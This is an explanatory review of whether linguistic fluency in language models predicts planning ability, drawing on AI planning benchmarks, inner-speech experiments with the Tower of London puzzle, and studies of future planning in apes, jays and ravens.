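# Does linguistic competence in language models predict open-ended planning?

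## What the question asks: linguistic competence, planning and prediction

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word of a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. By the early 2020s, the best LLMs wrote prose that readers could hardly tell from a person's. Planning is a different kind of skill. It means finding, before acting, a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, as in choosing the order of a delivery van's stops or of the work on a building site.

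People often judge how well someone plans by how well they talk. A candidate who explains a project clearly, for example, tends to get the job of running it. Whether it is safe to judge machines this way depends on how language and planning are related, a question that psychologists, neurologists and researchers of animal behaviour took up long before language models existed. The terms need defining first, because "good with language", "planning" and "predict" each have more than one meaning.

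### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in June 2024.

Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns: its grammar, word forms and word meanings. An English speaker knows that *blick* could be an English word but *bnick* could not, and says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. This competence shows in fluency, the production of well-formed and natural text.

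Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to do things in the world. The sentence "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" has simple grammar, but to say it sensibly, a speaker has to know that bars have an age limit and infer that this listener is too young. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four capacities behind such sentences: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning. These capacities are not specific to any one language. In an example from *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a bilingual person who switches languages changes grammar but keeps the same functional skills. Mahowald and colleagues do not list planning separately, but it is closest to formal reasoning, in which they include solving novel problems.

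People easily confuse the two competences, since until recently every fluent speaker they met was a person. Mahowald and colleagues call one resulting mistake the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and note that people attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very basic dialogue program of the 1960s. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model that fails at reasoning must be a poor model of language.

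Mahowald and colleagues found that the models of the time were close to human level in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. On BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people. GPT-4, however, did arithmetic well with small numbers and badly with large ones, and models of the period could write incoherent text such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." More training text improved formal skill drastically and functional skill less consistently. They concluded that learning to predict the next word is enough to master form but not necessarily function. They did not rule out mastery of function, because text contains a great deal of knowledge about the world.

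*Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found the same split within a single phrase. Small models trained on a human-sized amount of text learned the grammar of "let alone", as in "she can't boil an egg, let alone cook a dinner", but not its meaning.

The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better than the earlier verdict on models' abilities. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) kept the two categories but noted that reasoning had improved markedly through intensive post-training, the further training that developers do after training a model to predict the next word.

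### A planning problem, step by step

Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to reach London. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain planning with a delivery of this kind. The standard definition, which the researchers behind *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also use, describes a planning task as a bundle of five things, Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. For the delivery they are:

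- S, the states. The truck is in Paris or London, and the package is in Paris, in London or on the truck, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 states.
- A, the actions: drive in either direction, load in either city, unload in either city.
- γ, a rule that gives the new state after each action. It has no value where the action is impossible. Nobody can load in London a package that is still in Paris.
- s₀, the starting state, with truck and package both in Paris.
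- G, the goal states. There are two, because the package must be in London and the truck may be anywhere.

A plan is a list of actions. It is executable if each action is possible when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. If the goal is to deliver a package to London, "Load the package, drive to London, unload it" is valid, and no shorter plan is. "Drive to London" is executable but not valid. "Drive to London, load the package, unload it" is fluent English and contains the same three actions as the valid plan, but it fails at the second step because the package is not in London.

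Six states can be listed by hand. One truck, ten cities and ten packages give about 259 billion states, since the truck can be in any of the ten cities and each package can be in any city or on the truck (10 × 11¹⁰). Classical planners, which are search programs with no knowledge of any human language, find plans without visiting every state. They read the problem in a formal notation called PDDL.

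Tests of a language model do not separate the problem from the words. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, raised this as an objection to the claim that models had mastered language but not thought. A person who has lost language can still compose music or solve a puzzle, so a neurologist can test thought without words. A model receives the test as text and answers in text, so it may succeed through associations between words or fail because of an unlucky phrasing.

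The objection is sound, but planning tests can partly address it. Corrêa and colleagues gave models the same problems twice, once with meaningful names and once with every name replaced by a random string. The obfuscated version has the same structure but no longer offers clues from names like "load" and "truck", although the model still has to read the problem as text.

### When nobody supplies the moves

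The delivery problem defined the possible states, the available actions and the criteria for success in advance. In open-ended planning, at least one of these is not fully defined at the start.

Herbert Simon described the difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). A well-structured problem has, among other features, a definite test for any proposed solution and a space that can represent every state and every move. He contrasted this with an architect designing a house without a standard plan. The architect starts with no definite test of success, and the possible structures and materials have no natural limit (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides). Even careful drawings predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

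Design here means working out a new object, procedure or experiment that meets a purpose, and it is a form of open-ended planning. Herbert Simon linked design to planning when he defined a designer as anyone who "devises courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones" (quoted in Huppatz, 2015, *Revisiting Herbert Simon’s ‘Science of Design’*).

*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) defines research planning as turning a research idea into a concrete, testable plan. One of its ideas is to find out whether the answers a jailbreak gets from a model are still any good. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules. This rough goal leaves open which questions to put to the model, which attacks to try and how to measure the loss of quality. Two plans can differ on all of these and both be sound, so a test can't treat a single plan as the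 only right answer.

Huang and colleagues therefore could not use a pass-or-fail check. They derived a list of yes/no questions from the plan behind a published paper and had graders apply the list to each new plan. One question, for example, is whether the plan defines a measure of usefulness after a successful attack. Two human graders working independently agreed on 88.4% of the answers, and a third settled the rest, whereas careful checkers would not disagree about the truck in Paris. Because the list is based on one team's way of doing the study, Huang and colleagues aimed the questions at high-level choices, but a good plan that uses a different approach may still lose marks.

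The depth of this difference is disputed. Simon thought it was a matter of degree. Choosing a single chess move is a fairly well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Real problems become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver. In the delivery example, whoever reduced the problem to six states had already ruled out the train. Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of process for ill-structured problems.

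The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel argues in *Creative brains* (2014) that puzzles and design problems differ in kind, because a puzzle comes with its start, goal and permitted moves fully specified, whereas a designer has to construct the problem space along the way. If Simon is right, skill on delivery problems should carry over to research plans once a system can also do the preparing. If Goel is right, a high score on delivery problems is weak evidence about research plans, and any link between fluency and planning has to be tested separately for each kind of problem.

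### Three meanings of "predict"

The strongest claim is that any system that writes fluently can also plan. One fluent system that cannot plan would refute it. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, wrote fluently, and Corrêa and colleagues found that it solved none of their 360 planning tasks. Those tasks were hard, but earlier researchers had found language models unreliable on much easier ones.

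A weaker claim is that fluency and planning rank systems in the same order, so that the better writer of two models is usually the better planner. This can hold even if every model plans badly, but it is hard to test. Mahowald and colleagues observed that formal skill had levelled off at a high level in current models, and a test on which models score nearly the same cannot rank them. Harder language tests, such as questions about a long text, separate the models better but also measure reasoning and world knowledge. Some of the agreement between language and planning scores then comes from the choice of test.

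The remaining claim is that the same training produces both fluency and planning. Researchers can examine it by following one model through its training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with OLMo 2, an open model, and measures training in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The model passed 80% on every kind of grammatical contrast in BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on stories in which a character holds a false belief, and it got worse on some of these stories as training went on. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that well-formed prose emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in school mathematics or commonsense reasoning.

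The two studies show that, partway through training, a model's good grammar is no sign that it has acquired other skills. Neither study tested planning. A skill's late development also doesn't refute the claim about origins, since more of the same training might eventually supply it.

The claim that planning requires language would let us infer language from planning, whereas the question here is whether linguistic competence predicts planning. If planning required language, no animal or person without language could plan, but plenty of fluent systems might still plan badly. Even if planning doesn't require language, fluency might still rank language models fairly well by planning ability.

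### Abilities that separate and still rise together

Evidence that two abilities are separate often takes the form of a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. If a stroke patient fails a language test but passes a reasoning test, the language test may simply have been harder. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, difficulty alone cannot explain both results, and the natural conclusion is that the abilities depend on at least partly different things. Mahowald and colleagues cite such a pair for language and world knowledge. People with language deficits can often still reason about objects and events shown to them without words, while people with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, go on speaking as they lose facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

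A double dissociation is good evidence that one ability can survive without the other, but weaker evidence about how the underlying system is divided into components. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers damaged the parts of a simple electrical system one after another. The resulting double dissociations need not match the system's components, and typically would not.

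Language and planning can also occur separately in machines. Classical planners can plan without any language, while GPT-3.5 had linguistic competence but failed at planning. So neither ability guarantees the other, but these cases don't show whether a model with both abilities implements them in separate parts.

Linguistic competence and planning can be separate abilities and still rise together. Arms and legs have separate muscles, and injuring an arm doesn't weaken the legs, but people with strong arms still tend to have strong legs because some people exercise and others don't. Similarly, a language model's size, training data and developer's budget could raise both its fluency and its planning scores without either ability producing the other.

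A correlation of that kind lasts only as long as the shared cause dominates. Someone who trains only their arms will break the pattern, and so can a developer who trains a model specifically on reasoning. GPT-4.1 already wrote fluently but solved only 20 of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, while its successor GPT-5 solved 205. They think the improvement likely came from training aimed at reasoning problems. An evaluator using a rule of thumb learned from the older models would not have predicted it.

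### Why evaluators need the answer

Companies and government institutes test models for useful capabilities, such as running a project unsupervised, and for dangerous ones, such as organising a cyberattack. The easiest test is to talk to the model. If a model's fluency does not reliably reflect its planning ability, conversation is a poor guide to what it can plan. Testers may credit a fluent model with a plan that would fail at its second step, or dismiss a model whose answers are short or clumsy but whose plans would work. The second error is more serious when the capability is dangerous.

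Evaluators can check plans for closed problems without judging the writing. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the agents read each task only as an ordinary written brief, and a formal model that they never see determines whether a plan is correct. Open-ended plans have no such model, so somebody has to read them, and a reader may mistake a well-written plan for a good one. Language models can also be too generous as graders. Huang and colleagues tested five on research plans, and all five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit.

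## Language as an organiser of thought: from Vygotsky to experiments on inner speech

The idea that language organises planning is much older than language models. Its best-known champion was Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist whose *Thinking and Speech* appeared in 1934. *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning* (Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough, 2010) summarises his theory that flexible thinking grows out of conversation. A parent helping with a jigsaw says "try the corners first", and the child later says something similar aloud to nobody in particular. Psychologists call this private speech. As the child grows, it fades to a mutter and then becomes silent inner speech.

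Vygotsky gave planning a special place in his account of how language organises thought. Once children discover that they can plan by talking, he wrote, "a view of the future" becomes part of how they approach their surroundings. He also thought of speech as a barrier between an impulse and an act, since a child who says what she is about to do has a moment to do something else.

Some observations fit the theory. Lidstone and colleagues cite a study of 5- and 6-year-olds in which those who talked to themselves more solved a planning puzzle faster and more accurately. But children talk more when a problem is hard, and the talk may accompany good planning without causing it. To test whether inner speech helps with planning, experimenters have to block it.

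### A puzzle, and a way to block inner speech

Most of these experiments use the Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. Three coloured disks sit on three pegs. The tall peg can hold three disks, the middle peg two and the short peg one. The player moves one disk at a time, trying to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

Suppose a red disk is on the tall peg, and the middle peg holds a green disk with a blue one on top of it. The target is to have all three on the tall peg, with red at the bottom, then green, then blue. The shortest solution takes three moves. The player moves blue to the short peg, green onto red, and then blue onto green. Although blue has to finish on the tall peg, moving it there first would mean green could only go above it, which is the wrong order. The player therefore has to foresee the last move before making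 the first.

The three-disk puzzle has only 36 possible arrangements, and its rules fix every legal move. It is a closed problem, like the delivery from Paris to London, so results on it provide little direct evidence about open-ended planning. It also tests more than planning, because players have to remember the rules, resist tempting moves and stay focused on the task.

Experimenters block inner speech through articulatory suppression, in which participants repeat a word aloud, usually a day of the week, about once a second. This makes it hard for them to talk themselves through a problem, either aloud or silently. If they then do worse on the task, inner speech may have been helping.

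Doing two things at once could lower the score by itself, though, so careful experimenters add a condition in which the player taps a foot at the same rate. Tapping also takes movement, timing and some attention, but it leaves the voice free. Only the drop in score beyond that caused by tapping counts as evidence about inner speech. The two tasks seem reasonably matched for adults, since a 2003 study cited by Lidstone and colleagues found that repetition and tapping did equal harm on a purely visual test. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of such work and found that methods still differ a good deal between laboratories, which makes results hard to compare.

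### Children who had to plan before they moved

Lidstone and colleagues gave the puzzle to 30 children aged 7 to 10, once while they repeated "Monday" and once while they tapped a foot. Repetition made no difference. When the researchers went back to the videos, they found that the children had started moving after about three seconds and took no longer over five-move problems than over two-move ones. The children seem to have hardly planned at all, which might explain the result.

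A second experiment required 30 other children to plan ahead. Each child had to work out the moves in their head, say how many it would take, and only then touch the disks. This time the children solved fewer problems while repeating the word than while tapping. The result (F = 10.55, p = .003) corresponds to a moderate drop of about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference between each child's two scores. The drop was about the same on easy and hard problems.

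This experiment fits Vygotsky best among the planning experiments that compare word repetition with tapping, but repeating a word may simply have been harder than tapping. The children made mistakes in the word repetition on about 20% of problems and in the tapping on about 9%. The new procedure also made them hold a whole plan in memory. Lidstone and colleagues reply, fairly, that planning without memory hardly counts as planning, but this leaves open whether inner speech helped the children to find the plan or only to remember it. They also found that, on four-move problems, the more children talked to themselves while tapping, the more their performance tended to drop when they had to repeat the word (a correlation of .47). There was no reliable link at the other three levels of difficulty.

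The success rate in the tapping condition was nearly the same in the two experiments, 66.6% and 67.1%, even though the children hardly planned in one and had to plan in the other. Lidstone and colleagues suspect that the order of the problems, from easy to hard, helped the children who hardly planned.

### Adults: small effects and contradictory ones

With adults the results conflict. In *The Role of Memory in the Tower of London Task*, Phillips, Wynn and colleagues (1999) had 36 people solve the puzzle while doing various second tasks. Tasks that demanded a lot of attention hurt performance, whether they were verbal or spatial, but repeating a word improved it. According to Lidstone and colleagues, people who repeated a word started moving sooner, mostly on problems too complex to plan in full, and were no less accurate. The experiment had no tapping condition, but this matters less here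 because a second task and the loss of inner speech should both have hurt performance, and it did not fall.

Wallace, Peng and Williams (2017), in *Interfering with Inner Speech Selectively Disrupts Problem-Solving*, found the opposite in 51 young adults. Participants made an average of 4.67 unnecessary moves while repeating a word, which blocks inner speech, and 3.20 while tapping. These averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.46), but the difference in moves was slight. The twelve puzzles in each condition needed at least 60 moves in total, so participants took about 65 while repeating a word and about 63 while tapping.

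The average result also didn't hold for everyone. Of the 51 people, 32 did worse when repeating the word than when tapping, but 16 did worse when tapping and 3 did equally badly at both. Wallace and colleagues think people may truly differ in how much they rely on inner speech. They also concede that saying a two-syllable word may be more work than one tap of the foot. Part of the split is probably chance, since someone who happened to do badly while tapping could end up in the group of 16.

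Other studies have had mixed results. Wallace and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with children in which blocking inner speech harmed planning no more than a non-verbal task did, and they doubt the validity of one of the two studies with null results. *The Phenomenological Influence of Inner Speech on Executive Functions* grouped adults by the quality of their inner speech and found no difference between the groups on the puzzle, whether they worked normally, repeated a word or talked aloud. Age may also matter. Phillips, Gilhooly and colleagues (2003), in *Age, working memory and the Tower of London task*, found that older adults relied on verbal memory more than young adults did, and also relied on spatial memory.

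*Inner speech is used to mediate short-term memory, but not planning* (Williams, Bowler and Jarrold, 2012) may offer the most informative comparison. The study tested 15 autistic adults and 16 non-autistic adults of similar age and measured intelligence. Vygotsky's theory suggests that autistic people might use inner speech less, because they take part in less of the early conversation from which it is supposed to develop. Each participant solved nine five-disk puzzles in silence and nine while repeating a word.

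| Group | Moves in silence | Moves while repeating a word | People who needed more moves when repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 83.4 | 89.3 | 14 of 16 |
| Autistic adults | 84.9 | 84.5 | 6 of 15 |

The non-autistic adults planned much worse while repeating a word (d = 0.93), but without a tapping condition we can't tell how much of the decline came from simply doing a second task. The autistic adults planned no worse while repeating a word, and in silence they had planned about as well as the others. They were able to use inner speech, since repeating a word disrupted their memory for a series of pictures, but they seem to have used something else for the puzzle. Their planning scores correlated with their scores on a test of arranging blocks into patterns (r = .64), while the two were unrelated among the non-autistic adults. Williams and colleagues ran that analysis after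 seeing the main result, and on 15 people, so it only hints at visual planning and is weaker evidence than the groups' similar scores in silence.

### People who report little inner speech

Word-repetition experiments block inner speech for a few minutes in people who are used to having it. Another approach is to look for people who never relied on it. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) drew on 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, including whether they talk problems over with themselves. They tested 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little.

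The second group did worse on tasks involving words. Participants were shown five written words and asked to type them in order. On an ordinary list, the second group placed 3.7 words correctly on average, compared with 4.2 for the others. They were also less accurate at judging from pictures whether the names of two objects rhyme. In both tasks, there was no gap among people who said they had talked aloud.

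This gap did not appear in a task that looks more like planning. Participants alternated between adding 3 to a number and subtracting 3 from it, and in one condition nothing on the screen reminded them which came next. Earlier experiments had shown that word repetition disrupts this kind of switching, which suggested that people keep track by telling themselves "add, subtract". Yet without reminders, the people with little inner speech got 93% right and the others 95%, a difference well within chance. Johanne Nedergaard attributes this to other strategies they have learned, the University of Copenhagen (2024) reports. Some said they tapped with the index finger for one kind of problem and the middle finger for the other.

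This suggests that blocking inner speech can make it seem more important than it is, because people who rely on it may do badly without it even if people who have never used it can do the same task well. However, Nedergaard and Lupyan did not include a planning task, and their sample was only big enough to detect fairly large differences.

The evidence also rests on people's reports about their own minds. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences in memory and rhyming but sees no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a reply to both papers, treats the absence of an inner voice as an experience to be described faithfully. Even if all the low scorers have some inner speech, they are still relevant to planning, because they have less of it than other people and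 switch tasks just as well.

### Deaf people who met language late

People with little inner speech still grew up with language, but some deaf people did not. Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born, and the child may pick up only fragments of speech. Some of these children first encounter a full language at school, and a few only as adults. If language builds the ability to plan, people who learned it late should have more trouble planning.

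Deaf children with deaf, signing parents see sign language from birth, so researchers can use them to separate the effects of deafness from those of a lack of early language. If these children plan as well as hearing children of the same age, and deaf children who were exposed to language late plan worse, then deafness alone cannot explain the difference.

A result of that kind would bear on Vygotsky's theory more directly than word repetition does, because it would concern years of development rather than a few minutes of interference. It would still be correlational, and a child who cannot follow the talk at home misses not only grammar but also explanations, instructions, and stories about what other people did and why. Lower scores would also be far from showing that these children cannot plan.

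### Chimpanzees and the smaller pile

Experiments with chimpanzees show how much symbols can help an animal that has no language. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, offered chimpanzees two piles of sweets. Each animal received the pile it did not choose, so it could get more by choosing the smaller one. The chimpanzees kept choosing the larger pile.

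Then the experimenters replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, and all the animals immediately began to choose the smaller number and collect the larger reward, without having learned a new rule. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson later reported the same improvement in chimpanzees that already knew what the numerals stood for, and they explained the failure with sweets as a bias towards the food itself. A numeral represents six sweets without looking or smelling like them. Vlamings et al. (2006), who review this work on great apes, similarly describe the proposed benefit of symbols as letting the animal deal with the quantity with less interference from the appeal of the food.

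The result comes close to Vygotsky's idea of speech as a barrier between impulse and act, but the chimpanzees had no speech, only a handful of learned signs and nothing resembling grammar. The signs also seem to be helpful but not necessary. *Brown Lemurs (Eulemur fulvus) Can Master the Qualitative Version* describes two lemurs that learned a reversed-reward rule with pairs of different foods and applied it to new pairs without symbols. Choosing between two quantities is also a much smaller achievement than planning. The chimpanzees gained control over a single tempting choice, which a planner also needs, for instance to keep the blue disk off the tall peg.

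### Medium or aid

These findings bear on two accounts of what language contributes to planning. On the first account, language is the medium in which we plan, and a plan is made of something like sentences, so planning is impossible without language. A few philosophers go further and hold that all thought requires language. Asoulin, in *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), names Donald Davidson, Michael Dummett and John McDowell. On the second account, language helps a planner that can work without it, by supplying labels that pick out what matters, reminders of the goal, and knowledge that other people have gathered.

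If language is the medium of thought, blocking it should severely impair planning in nearly everyone. If it is an aid, the impairment should be modest, occur mainly in people who habitually use language to plan and on tasks that strain memory, and shrink when someone finds a substitute.

The evidence mostly fits the aid account. Over twelve puzzles, the adults in Wallace and colleagues' study made only about one and a half more unnecessary moves when repeating a word than when tapping. The autistic adults planned just as well with their inner speech blocked, and in Phillips and Wynn's experiment people got faster. Finger tapping seems to have served the same purpose as "add, subtract". The second experiment with children leans the other way, but it shows reduced skill, not a complete lack of it. The chimpanzee results fit the idea of labels particularly well. So does an experiment by Lupyan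 (2009), in which verbal interference made ordinary adults worse at grouping things by a single perceptual feature but left them able to group things that belong together in a situation. A visual interference task did not have this selective effect.

A defender of the medium account can reasonably reply that repeating "Monday" ties up the voice but does not switch off a person's knowledge of English. People can repeat a word while following what someone else says, so the sentences that make up a plan may still be forming underneath. Asoulin denies that language is necessary for thought, since birds and insects keep track of time, number and place without it. But he argues that the mechanisms beneath language, as distinct from English or Italian, give people certain kinds of thought that other animals lack. For example, people can recombine ideas freely, so anyone who can think that the dog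 chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Word repetition experiments could not refute this claim. Patients who have lost language itself through brain damage provide a stricter test, and neurologists have given some of them the same puzzle.

The Tower of London also leaves out the part of the aid account that matters most for open-ended planning, which is language's role in passing on knowledge. Moving three disks takes no knowledge from other people, but someone planning a clinical trial or a bridge depends on such knowledge at every step, and nearly all of it reached them in words. Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues argue in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (2025) that language can carry anything from recipes to scientific findings, and that a system that learns to predict it picks up expertise in many fields. They think this helps to explain why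 training on text gave language models such a wide range of skills.

If they are right, fluency and knowledge of how people usually do things both come from text, so a model with a great deal of one will probably have a great deal of the other. That gives some reason to expect a fluent model to write a sensible plan for a familiar job. It gives less reason to expect a good plan for a job that nobody has described, because the model would have to find the steps itself. The comparison between a model's chain of thought and private speech should not be taken too far either. In the same symposium, Thomas Griffiths reported that writing out extra steps made models worse at some tasks on which deliberate thinking also makes people worse.

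## Animals that prepare for the future without language: experiments from 2006 to 2025

One clear case of an animal planning would refute the view that language is the medium of planning. Since 2006, experimenters have looked for such a case, mostly in great apes and the crow family. These animals had no words, or even numerals like those that helped chimpanzees choose the smaller pile of sweets.

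An animal's behavior can help it later without being planned. The National Wildlife Federation's *Planning for a Hungry Day* (2007) describes migration, nest-building and hoarding as automatic responses to inborn or environmental cues. Scrub jays have such a strong urge to hide things that they will hide stones when they have no food. Experimenters therefore had to rule out inborn routines, and critics soon demanded that they rule out learned ones as well.

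### What would count as planning

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that animals other than humans cannot prepare for a future event when it concerns a need they don't have at present (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). On this view, a person can shop for breakfast after a heavy dinner, but an ape that has just eaten will not put food aside for tomorrow's hunger, even though it looks for food when it is hungry.

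The psychologist Endel Tulving reached a similar position by studying memory. He distinguished knowledge of facts from episodic memory, in which a person mentally returns to an event they experienced. A person can know when and where Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence without remembering the event. Remembering last night's dinner, however, usually brings back the room and the company. Tulving thought that only humans have episodic memory, and that the same ability lets them imagine the future.

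Evidence from some patients supports the link between memory and foresight. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing. A viral infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus, a brain structure essential to episodic memory. Wearing forgets events within seconds and cannot imagine his future, but he talks with people, plays the organ and conducts a choir, so in his case, at least, language has survived without foresight.

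Tulving's spoon test for animals takes its name from an Estonian folktale, which Science News' *Mental Leap* retells. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed in case the dream comes back. To pass the test, an animal must pick up a tool for later use at a time and place where the tool is useless.

### Apes that saved a tool

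Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave a version of this test to bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, a Plexiglas panel blocked the container, and the pipe lay beside a dowel, a dish and a bowl, none of which could release the grapes. The ape could take something with it to a waiting room. While it was away, the experimenters removed the panel and anything the ape had left behind. An hour later the ape returned and could get the grapes if it had brought the pipe back.

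Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 attempts each. Science News reports that they succeeded 7 times on average, but one ape succeeded only twice and another 15 times. The best scorer was an orangutan called Dokana. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that after an overnight wait of 14 hours, Dokana still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts.

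The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was not persuaded. The apes had used the pipe in training and knew nothing of the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare", he told Science News. An ape that has often got grapes with a pipe may simply like having the pipe. He also pointed out that most of the apes did not bring it back consistently until halfway through the experiment, which would fit with their gradually learning that carrying it led to grapes.

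Mulcahy and Call had anticipated this objection. In a further experiment, four apes received a reward whenever they came back with the right tool, but there was no container to use it on. If the apes had merely been associating the tool with food, they should have learned to bring it here too. Two never did, and the other two seldom did. The control is weaker than it looks, though, because the apes in the main experiment had an extra reason to value the tool, having used it to get the grapes. In the control, the food came long after they picked up the tool, with no visible connection between the two, and animals learn slowly from such distant rewards.

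Results with tokens have also been hard to interpret. Dufour and Sterck found that chimpanzees did poorly when they had to keep a token and later exchange it with a human for food, and other researchers cited this as evidence that apes lack foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) repeated the experiment, and both chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded, which removed that piece of evidence. But the apes had been trained so much that they may have picked the token because it had so often earned them food, and only later recalled what to do with it, so their success is not much evidence of foresight.

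None of this directly tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because an ape that expects grapes in an hour probably wants grapes already. Testing it requires an animal whose present and future needs differ.

### Jays that stored breakfast

Western scrub jays live partly on food they have hidden. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment that used this habit, published in 2007 by Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. Eight jays lived in cages with three rooms in a row. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide, then went without food until morning. On alternate mornings they spent two hours in one of the end rooms. One end room always had breakfast and the other never did.

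After three mornings in each room, the jays received whole nuts one evening and could hide them in sand-filled trays in both end rooms. They put about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. The birds might just have hidden food wherever they had felt hungry, so in a second experiment both rooms had breakfast, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

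The design is strong because each jay had only one chance to hide food, so it could not have learned from experience that nuts hidden in the empty room would be useful the next morning. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation, which Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) call compensatory caching in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*. Jays may have an inborn tendency to spread each kind of food evenly, and so hide more of it wherever they have seen less of it. This would protect their stores from a thief that raids one place, and a jay could do it without anticipating what it will eat the next morning.

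Other experiments with jays separated present from future needs more directly. An animal that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in that food but not in others. Scrub jays and Eurasian jays that had just eaten plenty of a food still hid it if they were going to need it later. This is not a clear exception to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the birds hid and recovered food several times. When a jay found its store, it could have remembered which earlier choice had turned out well, and then repeated that choice.

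Amodio and colleagues note that neither rival explanation accounts for every jay experiment, but that together they do. Someone who thinks the jays plan can reply that one explanation for all the results is simpler than two partial ones. This argument has some force, though jays could well have both habits. Researchers can only settle the question with an experiment in which planning and the rival explanations predict different results.

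### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Jays hide food naturally, so critics could attribute their success to a specialised instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. In one, ravens opened a box by dropping a stone of the right size into it, and in the other they traded a bottle cap to a human for food.

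The five hand-raised ravens first learned what the stone and the cap were for, in five training trials with the stone and 35 with the cap. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. In the test, a raven chose an object from a tray where it could not see the box or the person it would trade with, and later got a chance to use the object. In some trials the tray also held a piece of dog kibble, which the raven could eat at once but valued less than the later reward. Four ravens took part in each task at first, and three in the later stone experiments.

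| Delay before use | Kibble on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens then usually used what they had chosen. After the 17-hour delay, they chose and used the stone in 89% of trials and the cap in 96%. They did want the kibble, because they always took it when the tray held no stone or cap.

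Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think this was planning. First, the ravens chose the right object in all eight first trials, before any of them could have learned that saving it would be rewarded. Second, the birds gave up the kibble more readily when the better reward came sooner, so they seem to have taken the delay into account. If they had liked the stone and the cap for their own sake, the delay should have made no difference.

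### How learned values could produce the same behaviour

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tried to reproduce these results by simulating an animal that learns values without imagining anything. The simulation relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn new behaviours to hear the click.

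In Lind's model, the animal sees a situation S, performs an action B and finds itself in a new situation S′. It then updates two memories:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the value of doing B in situation S, and w is the value of being in S. The new situation S′ has an inborn value u′, which is high for food and zero for a bottle cap, and a learned value w′. The learning rate α determines how far each memory moves towards the new information. The w′ term is the important one because it lets value pass backwards from the food to the situation before it, and then to the one before that.

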